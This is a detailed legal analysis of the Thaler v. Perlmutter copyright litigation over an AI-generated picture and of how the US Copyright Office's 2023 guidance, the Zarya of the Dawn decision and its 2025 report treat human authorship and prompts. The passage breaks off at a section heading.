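# Judge Beryl Howell's Thaler ruling and its influence on Copyright Office AI policy and later cases

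## What did Judge Howell decide, and what did she leave open?

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, decided on 18 August 2023, Judge Beryl Howell of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., held that US copyright does not cover a picture that a machine made alone. The plaintiff, Stephen Thaler, is a computer scientist who builds AI systems, and the defendant, Shira Perlmutter, headed the US Copyright Office as Register of Copyrights. The case concerned the human authorship requirement, under which a work can have US copyright only if a human being created it. The Office had applied that rule for decades and had restated it for AI in guidance published in March 2023.

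### Copyright, registration and review in court

Under the U.S. Copyright Act of 1976, copyright attaches automatically to "original works of authorship" as soon as someone fixes them in a tangible medium. The author gets exclusive rights, such as the right to copy the work and to make new works from it, generally for the author's life plus 70 years.

Registration is a separate step, in which the Copyright Office examines a claim and, if it finds the work eligible, records it and issues a certificate. The government's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) explains that registration has considerable benefits. The owner of a US work generally cannot sue for infringement until the Office has registered the work or refused to. Some money remedies are available only if the work was registered before the infringement, and a certificate can serve as initial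 evidence that the copyright is valid.

An applicant whom the Office turns down can ask for reconsideration twice, first from the Office's Registration Program and then from its Review Board, whose decision is final. The applicant can then sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), under which courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law. The judge works as an appeals court would, finding no facts and normally looking only at the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had before it when it decided. The agency must defend the decision on the reasons it gave at the time.

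Howell reasoned that because a registration certificate only confirms a copyright that has existed since the work's creation, a work the Office rightly refuses as ineligible never had copyright. Her ruling on Thaler's application therefore also decided whether anyone could own rights in the picture.

### The application and the three refusals

Thaler called his system the Creativity Machine and the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. His lawyer, Ryan Abbott, wrote in a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that Thaler applied to register the picture on 3 November 2018. IPWatchdog (2022) gave the same date in its report on the final refusal, but the appeal court later gave the date as 19 May 2019.

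On the form, Thaler named the Creativity Machine as the author and himself as the claimant. He described the work as "Created autonomously by machine" and gave "Ownership of the machine" as the reason he owned the rights. He also asked to hold the copyright "as a work-for-hire", on the theory that the machine had worked for him.

The Office refused registration on 12 August 2019 because the picture lacked human authorship. In his first request for reconsideration, Thaler wrote that it was "correct" that the work lacked "traditional human authorship", but he argued that the human authorship requirement was unconstitutional and had no support in statute or case law. He also argued that an AI should count as an author where it meets the other criteria, with the copyright going to the AI's owner. The Office refused again on 30 March 2020. Thaler repeated the concession in his second request,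 and the Review Board upheld the refusal on 14 February 2022. The Board accepted his statement that no human had contributed anything creative. It also rejected his work-for-hire theory because he and the machine had no contract.

Thaler sued under the Administrative Procedure Act. Both sides agreed on the key facts and asked for summary judgment, a ruling on the law without a trial.

### How Howell reached her answer

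The 1976 Act protects works of authorship and nowhere defines "author". Howell started with two dictionaries, which describe an author as the source or creator of an intellectual or artistic work. She took from them that a copyrightable work needs an originator with the capacity for "intellectual, creative, or artistic labor". That alone settles little, because anyone who thinks machines can do creative labor could accept every word of it. So she asked outright whether the originator must be human, answered yes, and rested the answer on history. (A footnote disposes of sentient non-humans with a law professor's joke: by the time refugees from an intergalactic war have asylum in Iceland, copyright will be the least of our problems.)

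Howell's history begins with the Constitution, which lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights in order to promote "the progress of science and useful arts". She wrote that the founders saw those rights as a way to encourage individuals to create. "Non-human actors need no incentivization", she reasoned, so copyright was not designed to reach them. That is true of the machine, but it has little bearing on whether its owner needs an incentive. Thaler argued on appeal that the rule discourages the people who build and run creative AI. The appeal court, not Howell, answered that they can still seek rights in works they make with AI's help.

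Under the Copyright Act of 1909, only a "person" could "secure copyright for his work". A House report on the 1976 Act shows that Congress meant to keep the old standard of original authorship "without change". Howell concluded that the 1909 Act covered only human creators and that this had not changed since. Her inference is a little hasty, because lawyers also use "person" for companies, and Abbott later argued that corporations have been authors for more than a century. But a corporation becomes an author by taking the place of the people who did the work, so corporate authorship gives little support for treating a machine as the author of a work no human made.

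The photograph case, *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), carries more weight. The Supreme Court upheld copyright in photographs even though a camera mechanically reproduces whatever is in front of it. The Court reasoned that the photographer had formed a mental conception of the picture, then given it form by posing the sitter, choosing the costume and draperies, and arranging the light and shade. Howell treated human involvement in the work and "ultimate creative control" over it as the key. She found the same idea of the author in *Mazer v. Stein* (1954) and *Goldstein v. California* (1973). No one in these three cases claimed that a non-human was the author, so they are better evidence of what the justices assumed than of anything they decided about machines.

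Lower courts had already considered works attributed to non-human authors. *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997) concerned a book that supposedly contained the words of celestial beings. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, required "some element of human creativity" and found it because people had chosen the questions to put to the beings and had selected and arranged the answers. In a New York case from 2000, a woman had filled nearly thirty notebooks with dictation from a "Voice", and the court upheld the copyright because she and two collaborators had edited the notes into a book. In a 1941 case, the plaintiff claimed only to have transcribed letters from a spirit named Phylos the Thibetan, and the court found no infringement when someone else copied the messages.

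Howell also cited *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), in which the Seventh Circuit refused copyright in a cultivated garden because its form came from the forces of nature, even though a person had planned the first arrangement of the plants. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), another case she cited, the Ninth Circuit held that a macaque could not sue over photographs it had taken of itself. Howell acknowledged that the court had decided only who may sue and had left open whether the photographs had copyright.

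These cases fit the result against Thaler, who could cite no case that went the other way. They are much less clear about a person who works with AI. The *Urantia* claimants won because they had asked questions and arranged the answers, which looks a good deal like prompting an AI and selecting from its output. But the garden's planner lost despite having a design.

### Thaler's arguments

Howell agreed with Thaler's best point, that copyright has repeatedly expanded to cover new technology, but she found that it had never covered works that technology generates "absent any guiding human hand". The 1976 Act protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", and she wrote that copyright "is designed to adapt with the times". But that statutory phrase describes the medium, and every earlier expansion had still involved human creativity.

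Thaler's other two theories were about how the copyright could pass from the machine to him. Under the work-made-for-hire rule, the law treats an employer as the author of what an employee creates on the job, and Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee. Alternatively, he relied on common-law property rules, which can give the owner of a thing whatever it produces. Howell thought both theories "put the cart before the horse" because they concern who owns a copyright, and here there was no copyright to own. She added in a footnote that the work-for-hire rules require a human creator in any case, because one definition refers to an employee's work within "his or her employment" and the other requires a signed agreement, which a machine cannot make.

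Sauer and colleagues later gave a plainer answer to the property argument. The Act separates ownership of a copyright from ownership of the object that embodies the work, so owning the machine might entitle Thaler to the physical copies it produces, but nothing more.

### Why the holding is narrow

In court, Thaler gave a different account of how the picture was made. He stated in his brief that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI to create the Work", that he controlled the system entirely, and that it operated only at his direction. If Howell had accepted this account, she would have faced the question that matters to most artists who use AI, which is whether directing a system makes someone the author of its output.

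Judge Howell declined to consider Thaler's new statements because they came too late and, she wrote, "directly contradict the administrative record". Thaler had told the Copyright Office on the form that the machine worked autonomously, had confirmed this in both requests for reconsideration, and had never tried to correct it.

Howell assumed that the Creativity Machine worked alone, without making a factual finding, because Thaler had told the agency so and a court reviewing an agency decision under the Administrative Procedure Act works from the agency's record. She held only that a work has no US copyright if no human took part in making it. Some of her sentences sound broader, such as "Human authorship is a bedrock requirement of copyright", but they do not explain what a human has to do to qualify. If an artist wrote fifty prompts and repainted part of the result, both the artist and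 an examiner refusing the application could quote that sentence in support.

In the petition to the Supreme Court, Abbott disputes part of this account, pointing out that Thaler had told the Office he was the system's user and programmer. That is compatible with what Howell wrote, since a person can program and run a machine without shaping a particular picture, and in the same petition Abbott argues that the Court should hear the case partly because Thaler "specifically disclaimed a traditional authorial contribution".

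### The questions she listed

Howell wrote that artists were putting AI "in their toolbox" and that "challenging questions" would arise as human creativity moved further from the making of the final work. These included how much human input makes the user of an AI system the "author" of a generated work, how far protection of the resulting image would extend, how to judge originality when a system may have trained on unknown earlier works, and how copyright might best encourage creative work involving AI. She cited an October 2022 letter in which Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons had asked the patent and copyright offices to set up a national commission on such matters. She left these questions open, writing that the case before her was "not nearly so complex."

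The passage is dicta, meaning that the judge did not need it to reach the result, so it is not precedent. Even a federal trial judge's holding does not bind other judges, including those in the same court. The passage also consists of questions, though asking "how much human input is necessary" suggests that some amount would be enough. The Copyright Office gave its own answer in a January 2025 report, and the artist Jason Allen has raised the question in a lawsuit over a picture he made with AI.

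### The appeal

Thaler appealed in October 2023, and the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit affirmed Howell's ruling on 18 March 2025. Judge Patricia Millett wrote the opinion, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and Judges Robert Wilkins and Judith Rogers joined it, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Denial of Copyright to AI 'Author' Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025).

Millett reached the same result as Howell, but on largely new grounds. Howell had started with dictionary definitions. In response to one that Thaler cited, Millett wrote that reading a statute takes more than "a sympathetic dictionary definition", and she looked to the rest of the Act instead. Copyright vests immediately in the author, who must therefore be able to own property. It usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. A widow, widower or child can inherit the author's power to end certain transfers, a transfer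 of ownership needs a signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Machines have no heirs or intentions, and the Act treats them as tools wherever it mentions them.

Millett conceded that none of these provisions is a test of authorship by itself. Childless people can be authors, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrightable books while the law forbade them to own the copyrights. Her argument is about the statute "taken as a whole", and it is stronger than Howell's argument from the word "author" alone because an opponent has to explain how provisions about an author's widow could apply to a machine.

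Millett's second ground was the Copyright Office's earlier position on authorship. The Register of Copyrights had raised the question of computer authorship in a 1966 report, and from 1973 the Office's manual of practice required works to owe their origin to "a human agent". Congress used the word "author" again in the 1976 Act, and the court inferred that Congress had adopted the Office's meaning. Millett also cited CONTU, a commission that Congress created in 1974 to study copyright and new technology, which described the computer as an "inert instrument". CONTU's final report came out in 1978, two years after the Act, but she treated it as evidence of what people already thought in 1976, which is plausible and somewhat convenient. The court did not simply defer to the Office and exercised its own judgment on what the statute means, but the Office's earlier position influenced this part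 of its argument.

The two opinions differ more in how they treat the Constitution. Howell used the constitutional purpose of copyright to help interpret the statute. The Office asked the appeal court to hold that the Constitution requires a human author, but the panel declined because the statute was enough to decide the case. Under the panel's reasoning, Congress could remove the human authorship requirement by amending the Act, unless a later court finds that the Constitution forbids it.

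The panel was as strict as Howell about the facts. Thaler claimed to be the author because he had made and used the machine, but the panel did not decide that claim because he had given up the argument before the Office. Millett wrote that the rule "does not prohibit copyrighting work" made with AI's assistance, provided the author is the person who "created, operated, or used" the system. This is friendlier to artists than anything in Howell's opinion, but Millett did not say how much operating or using is enough. In the full text, which Abbott attached to his petition, she mentions the Office's refusal to register the AI-generated images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and the criticism of such decisions. She wrote that disagreements over where to draw that line were "neither here nor there in this case".

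After the D.C. Circuit's decision, Abbott accused the Copyright Office of "extrastatutory policymaking", while the Office said the court had reached the correct result, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Copyright For AI-Created Artwork*. On 12 May 2025, the court denied Thaler's requests for a rehearing by the panel and by the full court. No judge had asked for a vote on a full-court rehearing, according to the D.C. Circuit's order in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

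### The Supreme Court

When Abbott took the case to the Supreme Court on 9 October 2025, he reworded the question. Howell had asked about a work "generated autonomously by a computer", while Abbott asked about AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". His question is broader, because someone might direct a machine closely without contributing in any traditional way, and much of the petition addresses it. Abbott wrote that courts protect lucky photographs and a copyist's accidental variations, and that they have never denied a photographer copyright for lack of "sufficient control" over the result.

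Sauer and colleagues replied that no one in those photography cases had named the camera as the sole author. Thaler had disclaimed any creative part in the picture, so his case raised no question about "the nature or extent of the human contribution" that registration requires. Patently-O's *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case* (2026) called the brief restrained because it kept to the statute's text and structure and made no policy argument about innovation.

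The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as Reuters reported in *US Supreme Court declines to hear dispute over copyrights for AI-generated material* (2026). It did so without comment, Bomboy noted in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). SCOTUSblog's docket for *Thaler v. Perlmutter* shows that the government first waived its right to respond and that the Court then requested a response, so the petition probably got a closer look than most.

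The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case sets no precedent and implies no view on whether the D.C. Circuit was right. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) describes that court's opinion as "standing, and unaddressed by the Supreme Court". Thaler's challenge to the Copyright Office's refusal to register the work has therefore failed. The opinion binds the federal trial court in Washington, where Howell sits, but appeal courts elsewhere can choose whether to follow it. The justices often wait for appeal courts to disagree before taking a case, and the government had stressed that there was no such disagreement.

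IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that the Court denied review despite requests from both sides of the authorship debate to clarify the law. One outside brief described "continued silence" as "no longer helpful", and Abbott had warned that a later case would come "too late" to undo the damage to creative uses of AI. A later applicant could still tell the Copyright Office at the start what he or she did to make the picture, an option Thaler gave up in 2018.

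## Did the ruling shape the Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance?

The ruling did not shape the guidance, which took effect on 16 March 2023, five months before Howell ruled on 18 August. Thaler's application to register his picture did play a part. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) uses the picture as its first example of why applicants needed advice about AI, and mentions in a footnote that Thaler was challenging the Office's refusal to register it in court.

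The Office had told Howell that the guidance was coming. In its brief of 7 February 2023, which Thaler's lawyers, Brown Neri Smith & Khan, later reprinted in the *Appellant's Appendix*, the Office said it was "preparing registration guidance for works generated by using AI" and working on a notice of inquiry, a formal request for public comment. It published that notice on 30 August, twelve days after the ruling, but had already announced it in the February brief and again in the guidance.

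### The older rules

The Office's test for computer-made works dates from the Register's annual report for 1965, published in 1966. The Register thought the "crucial question" was whether a work is "basically one of human authorship", with the computer as an assisting instrument, or whether a machine conceived and executed the "traditional elements of authorship". These elements are literary, artistic or musical expression, and choices such as how to select and arrange material.

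The Office keeps its rules for examiners in a manual, the *Compendium of U.S. Copyright Office Practices*. The 1973 edition already required works to have a human origin and gave shapes formed by liquid petroleum as an example of what the Office would not register. In 1984 the Office added that it would not register works made by mechanical processes or random selection "without any contribution by a human author". The current edition, from 2021, repeats the 1965 test and excludes works that a machine produces randomly or automatically "without any creative input or intervention from a human author".

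That last rule easily covers Thaler's picture, since he had told the Office that no human contributed to it. It fits AI art made from prompts less well, because someone who writes a long and inventive prompt has surely given some creative input. The 1965 test is stricter because it depends on who conceived and executed the expression in the finished work. The Office relied on that test for prompts in its guidance.

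When the Review Board refused Thaler's claim in February 2022, it applied the human authorship requirement to modern AI but gave no guidance on works made by a person and a machine together. The Office had to deal with such a work later that year.

### *Zarya of the Dawn*

Kris Kashtanova, an artist and AI consultant, wrote the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and made its pictures with Midjourney, a service that generates images from written prompts. The Office registered the first issue on 15 September 2022. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Pilot Public Records System Mistakenly Reflects Cancellation of Registration* (2023), news spread widely that this was the first known registration of an AI-generated work.

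The application had not excluded the AI-generated images. According to Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images*, Kashtanova announced the registration on Instagram and said they had been "open" with the Office about how they made the book, but the Office disagreed. Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright?* reports that the Office read online press accounts of Midjourney's role. On 28 October, the Office warned Kashtanova that it would cancel the registration unless they could show "substantial human involvement" in making the book.

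Kashtanova's lawyers answered on 21 November. They called Midjourney an "assisting instrument", the phrase from the 1965 test, and claimed that "every element of the Work reflects Kashtanova's authorship", as Bloomberg Government's *Artist Fights for Copyright for AI-Assisted Graphic Novel* (2022) reported. They compared Midjourney to a camera, according to Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel*. They argued that Kashtanova had supplied the "modicum of creativity" that the Supreme Court required in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). As a fallback, they argued that the book was a compilation, because Kashtanova had selected and arranged the text and images.

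In its decision of 21 February 2023, the Office accepted the fallback and rejected the rest. It found that Kashtanova was the author of the text and of the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the text and pictures. It wrote that the individual images "are not the product of human authorship". It cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one covering the text and the arrangement of "text created by the author and artwork generated by artificial intelligence", as Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"* records. Reprinting the comic would therefore infringe Kashtanova's copyright, but copying a single unedited picture from it would not.

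The Office's reasoning about the images began with how Midjourney works. The system starts with a field of visual "noise" and refines it using tokens, the small units into which it breaks a prompt. Creative Commons' *Zarya of the Dawn* (2023) quotes the Office as saying that a prompt can "influence" the result, but that its writer does not "actually form" the picture and is not the "master mind" behind it. The Office also stressed that users cannot predict what Midjourney will produce.

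Kashtanova had also edited some of the pictures, changing details such as shading and age lines. *Zarya of the Dawn Expands Copyright Standards for AI-Generated Art* reports only that the Office found these edits insufficient. A Verge article copied on techyes is more precise, saying that the Office called some changes "too minor and imperceptible" and could not assess others. Documenting a tiny edit does not make it sufficient, but keeping the unedited picture at least lets an artist show an examiner what changed.

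Four days after the decision, IPWatchdog's *Recognizing AI-Assisted Art* (2023) sided with Kashtanova and argued that the Office had used the wrong legal standard. The criticism is somewhat persuasive on predictability, since a painter who flings paint at a canvas cannot predict the result either but is still considered its author. *Feist* helps Kashtanova less, because it sets how much creativity a work needs, and the Office was asking whose creativity was in the pictures. Even a very creative prompt may leave most of the drawing to Midjourney.

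### What the examiner asks

The guidance came out three weeks after the *Zarya* decision and turned its approach into a general procedure for applications involving AI. An examiner starts with the 1965 question and looks at how the AI tool operates and how the applicant used it to create the final work. The Office calls this a case-by-case inquiry, but it is fairly firm about one common case, and will not register a complex text, picture or piece of music that the system produces from a person's prompt alone.

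The Office compares such prompts to "instructions to a commissioned artist". A client who orders a portrait of her dog decides what the picture will show, but the painter decides how to paint it, so the painter is the author. When an AI system replaces the painter, the client is still not the author, and the machine cannot be one, so no one owns a copyright in the picture. The Office gives the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. She can expect a recognizable poem on that subject, but the system determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure.

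The Office grants in a footnote that asking for revisions, as most serious users do, may give the user more influence, but says that the system still decides how to carry them out. In another footnote, it accepts that a prompt may be creative enough for its own copyright, which does not extend to the output. The Office based all of this on its understanding of the systems "currently available", so a tool that gave users closer control could lead to a different answer.

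Copyright can still protect what a person adds to AI-generated material, including a creative selection or arrangement of it and changes that are substantial enough, but it does not protect the AI-generated material itself. Artists and musicians can use ordinary tools, such as Photoshop and guitar pedals, without losing authorship of their work. But when an artist uses Photoshop's AI features, the Office analyzes the result as it would any other AI output.

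### Filling in the form

Applicants must disclose AI-generated content and briefly explain what the human author contributed. They must also disclaim any AI-generated content that is more than de minimis. The Office gives no figure for that threshold. The closest measure is its existing rule for borrowed material, which does not require applicants to disclaim brief quotes and short phrases.

Suppose a writer has written a children's story, generated twenty pictures for it with prompts, laid them out with the text, and then repainted much of the cover picture herself. She has to use the Standard Application, because the Office's other forms have no field for disclaimers. She could fill it in like this:

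| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author | Her own name. She does not list the AI system or the company behind it. |
| Author Created | "Text; selection and arrangement of my text and the AI-generated pictures; repainting of cover picture" |
| Material Excluded | "Artwork generated by artificial intelligence" |
| Note to CO (optional) | A sentence on how she made the cover and what she repainted |

The middle part of the second entry is a shortened version of a template in the guidance. The template's wording is almost the same as that of Kashtanova's replacement registration.

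The story should qualify for copyright, and the layout probably would too, as Kashtanova's did. Whether the cover qualifies depends on how much she repainted. If she only touched up the lips or the shading, the Office will probably refuse to protect those edits, as it did with Kashtanova's. The other nineteen pictures remain free for anyone to copy. If she doesn't know how to fill in the form, she can state that the book contains AI-generated material, and the Office will contact her.

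In January 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office told a court that it had registered thousands of works made with AI (*Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). It filed that brief in a lawsuit brought by Jason Allen, who had refused to disclaim the Midjourney image beneath his own edits.

### Correcting an earlier registration

Other applicants must also have left AI out of the form, as Kashtanova did, and the Office told them how to correct the omission. Those with pending applications contact the Public Information Office, whose staff add a note for the examiner. Those who already have a registration file a supplementary one that describes the human contribution and disclaims the AI-generated part. If the human contribution is sufficient, the Office issues a new certificate with its own number and date. The old registration stays on the record so that a court can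 decide which date counts if the owner later sues.

An owner who does nothing runs two risks. The Office may cancel the registration if it learns that the application left out essential information. In an infringement suit, a court may disregard the registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), "knowingly" includes willful blindness but not an honest mistake.

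The procedure's weak point is that it depends on applicants telling the truth. The Office receives about half a million applications a year. Thaler had pointed out in his June 2022 complaint that the Office "does not test, or have a means to test" whether a work came from an AI, and that it would have registered his picture if he had named his company as the author. The Office answered that applicants who mislead it "do so at their peril". The *Zarya* case supports both Thaler and the Office, since the Office caught the omission, but only because the press had written about the comic.

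### The guidance in Thaler's case

The lawsuit, rather than the ruling, may have influenced how the Office wrote the guidance. The guidance's legal section discusses many of the same cases as the Office's February brief against Thaler, in places with identical quotations. The brief also contains an early version of the guidance's argument about prompts. The Office wrote that even if Thaler had directed his AI to create artwork, that would not mean he had directed "the specific contents of any work". But the Review Board had already used several of the same cases in 2022, so the Office did not need the lawsuit to find them.

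There is less sign that the guidance influenced the Office's arguments in the case. The Office mentioned neither the guidance nor *Zarya* in its reply brief of 5 April, although the guidance seems to answer a complaint from Thaler's lawyers. They had complained on 7 March that the Office had shown no evidence of considering AI authorship "meaningfully in the past", and nine days later the Office published several pages on the subject. In the brief, the Office relied instead on the Copyright Act, on older cases about gardens, monkeys and celestial beings, and on the deference it thought courts owed to its expertise.

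The most likely reason is that the Office had to defend the refusal on the grounds the Board gave in February 2022, which could not include a document from March 2023. The Office may also have preferred to keep AI-assisted works out of the argument because it could win Thaler's case much more easily without them.

Howell cited neither document. She had probably read that the guidance was coming, because the page of the February brief that announces it also cites the letter from Senators Tillis and Coons, which she used when listing the questions she left open. The Office had written in the guidance that people who use prompts lack "ultimate creative control", and Howell used the same phrase about photographers. She could have taken it from the guidance, but it is ordinary enough that she could just as well have come up with it herself.

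Her ruling therefore supports only a small part of the guidance, a footnote that denies registration to material a machine generates with no human involvement. She did not review what the Office had written about prompts, disclosure or disclaimers, and she left open how much human input authorship requires, although the Office had already published its view. On 28 June 2023, seven weeks before she ruled, the Office held a public webinar on how to apply the guidance, according to the transcript in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023).

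The D.C. Circuit cited the guidance in March 2025. Millett used it only as evidence that the Office registers works made with AI when a human is the author. Her argument about the meaning of "author" relied on the Office's older documents, which Congress could have known about when it passed the 1976 Act.

Among the critics Millett mentioned, the Motion Picture Association had warned that the Office's "very broad definition" of generative AI could cover tools filmmakers have used for years, and a group of law professors called the guidelines "somewhat paradoxical" because applicants must demonstrate human contributions within works that AI generated. Millett quoted the guidance's statement that registration depends on the circumstances, but not the passage that follows, in which the Office refuses to register output made from a prompt alone.

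## How did the Copyright Office use the ruling in its 2025 report?

In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office relied on Howell's ruling mainly for the rule that copyright does not cover material AI generates by itself. Most of the report concerns works that people make with AI. The Office relied on older cases about artists, clients and a printer to analyze those works, and cited Howell on only one point.

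### The notice of inquiry

The Copyright Office first cited the ruling in its notice of inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023). The notice is dated 24 August, six days after Howell ruled, but the Office had told Senators Tillis and Coons in December 2022 that it planned such a notice. The Office cited the ruling in two footnotes, once to report that a court had affirmed the refusal to register Thaler's picture and once to support its statement that the law is "clear" in limiting copyright to works of human authorship.

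In the same sentence, the Office acknowledged that it was still unclear how to separate what a person creates from what AI generates. It asked whether people could become authors of AI output by choosing the system's training material or by giving it a series of prompts. Howell had listed a similar question, but the Office did not cite her list. Six days is very little time to rework a notice with 34 numbered questions, so the Office probably added the footnotes to a nearly finished text.

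The Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments from 67 countries, and about half dealt with copyrightability. The vast majority of commenters agreed that existing law was adequate and that copyright does not cover material made wholly by AI. They disagreed about what a person must contribute, a question Howell had not decided.

### Where the report cites Howell

The Office published its conclusions on 29 January 2025 as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). It cites the ruling in five places:

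| Part of the report | What the Office uses the ruling for |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Copyright cannot protect content that AI generates entirely |
| Summary of the March 2023 guidance | Copyright requires a human author |
| Legal background | A paragraph on the facts, the holding and the pending appeal |
| Analysis of prompts | Choosing one output among many does not make the user its author |
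| Arguments about incentives | Footnotes noting that music industry groups had quoted the ruling |

The Office's background paragraph accurately describes how narrow the case was. The Office calls Howell's court the first to specifically address the copyrightability of AI output, and notes that Thaler, by his own account, "played no role" in generating the picture. It is less careful with *Naruto*, the monkey photograph case, writing in the main text that the Ninth Circuit held the photographs could not be protected by copyright. A footnote gives the actual holding, that the monkey could not sue.

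The Office cites the ruling in support of a conclusion about AI-assisted works only once, in its analysis of prompts. It describes Howell as "holding" that the key to copyright is human involvement in a work and "ultimate creative control" over it. But she wrote this while explaining why photographs qualify, and Thaler's case gave her no reason to decide how much control a user needs. The Office had also used the phrase "ultimate creative control" in its guidance before she did, so the citation adds little to its existing view.

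Thaler's appeal was still pending when the report came out. The D.C. Circuit had heard argument in September 2024, and it affirmed the ruling seven weeks after the report's release. The report cites the ruling five times, but a reversal could have undermined more than those citations, because the Office's whole discussion of human contributions assumes that only humans can be authors. In December 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) called the affirmance "one major win" and described the picture as a work "claimed to be produced entirely by artificial intelligence".

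### Tools that assist

The U.S. Copyright Office distinguishes between using AI to assist a person's creativity and using it as a "stand-in" for that creativity. Film studios use AI to make actors look younger or to remove crowds from a shot, and the Office assured worried commenters that the studios would not lose their copyrights by doing so. A writer who asks a chatbot for ideas or an outline and then writes the book herself also keeps her copyright, since none of the output ends up in the book.

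The Office decided that copyright protection depends on how a person uses an AI system. One company, Scenario, had wanted it to depend on the type of AI platform. The Office's best example is a 2024 recording by the country singer Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke. The singer James Dupré performed the song, and Travis's team used an AI model trained on Travis's old recordings to turn the performance into Travis's voice. The Office registered the recording because the team had used AI as a tool rather than to generate expression. According to the applicant, the AI kept Dupré's phrasing and dynamics.

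### Why a prompt is not enough

The Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output. As an example, it gave Google's Gemini chatbot a prompt for a cat with glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather, along with terms for lighting, focus and composition. Gemini produced a cat with glasses and a pipe, but left out the "highly detailed wood" that the prompt also requested. The picture also had details the prompt did not mention, including the cat's breed, coloring, pose and expression, and a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

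The test clearly shows the gap for this prompt, but the prompt is a weak example. It is only about 45 words long, and several of them, such as "hdr 4k, 8k", describe technical quality rather than the picture's content. Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag had argued in their comment that someone who gives enough detail for the output to reflect her "original conception" should count as its author. The example does not refute their argument, because the prompt leaves out details such as the cat's breed.

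The Office compares the user to a client who commissions a work, as it did in 2023, but now strengthens the argument by citing cases. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the artist who made a sculpture was an author of it, although a nonprofit had conceived it. An appeals court had already found that the nonprofit's detailed suggestions did not make it an author. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), by contrast, a man who had directed a printer in detail was the author of the resulting map, because the printer's part was "rote or mechanical transcription".

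The Office accepts that prompting could one day be like the map case, if users gained so much control that the system's part became rote or mechanical. That is a very high bar, and the Office remarks in a footnote that such a system would raise questions about "the utility of AI in creative expression", presumably because people use these systems largely for what they add.

Other commenters objected that prompts do produce specific results. The Intellectual Property Owners Association pointed out that a user who asks Midjourney for a city under water gets an image of one. This example supports the Office's position, because a city under water is an idea, and copyright protects only the particular way someone expresses an idea. Universal Music made the same point with the example of a person who asks a musician friend for "a pretty love song in a major key" and then claims to have co-written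 it.

Howell's rule that copyright requires a human author does not settle whether someone who writes prompts is the author of the resulting image. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court also accepted that copyright requires a human author, and it held that a man was the author of a picture he had made with Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, by choosing more than 150 prompts and then making adjustments. The Office describes that decision in its survey of foreign law. A US court could likewise accept everything Howell held and still disagree with the Office about prompts.

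### Why repeating the prompt does not help

Many users revise a prompt dozens or hundreds of times until they get the picture they want. The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association compared them to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until it matches her vision. Some commenters relied on "authorship by adoption," the theory that a person becomes an author by accepting an unplanned result. The theory comes from a 1951 case in which a court wrote that an engraver who slipped when startled by thunder could adopt the slip as his own.

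The U.S. Copyright Office gave two reasons for rejecting arguments that writing and revising prompts makes a user the author of the output. First, copyright rewards originality, so the hours a user spends on prompts do not count. Second, a revised prompt works in the same way as the first one, so the user is only "re-rolling" the dice and choosing among the results. The Authors Guild had compared the process to spinning a roulette wheel. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, argued that someone who goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset does not become its painter by finding one.

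The dice comparison fits a user who keeps submitting the same prompt, but it is less fair to one who sees what is wrong with a picture and rewords the prompt to correct it. The Office notes elsewhere that Midjourney users can get nearly identical pictures from the same prompt by reusing the "seed", the number from which the system starts. This removes most of the randomness. The Office's better reason is that even such a user has not decided what the cat's face looks like.

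In the *Zarya* decision, the Office had relied partly on Midjourney's unpredictability. It now writes that a person's degree of control matters, not whether she can predict the result. Jackson Pollock could not predict every splash, but he chose the colors, layers and textures and moved his own body to apply the paint. This argument is better, although the Office still cites the variation between outputs as evidence that users lack control.

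The Office limited its conclusion about prompts to "current generally available technology". The Motion Picture Association had warned against a permanent rule, because prompts might become detailed enough to supply the substance of the output. The Office agreed that better control could change its answer, but added that new technology could also reduce users' control. ChatGPT already rewrote users' prompts before passing them to OpenAI's image generator, which put another step between the user's words and the picture. An applicant with a newer tool can therefore argue that the conclusion no longer applies, but she would have to show that the tool gives her more control, not just better-looking pictures.

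### Human work inside the output

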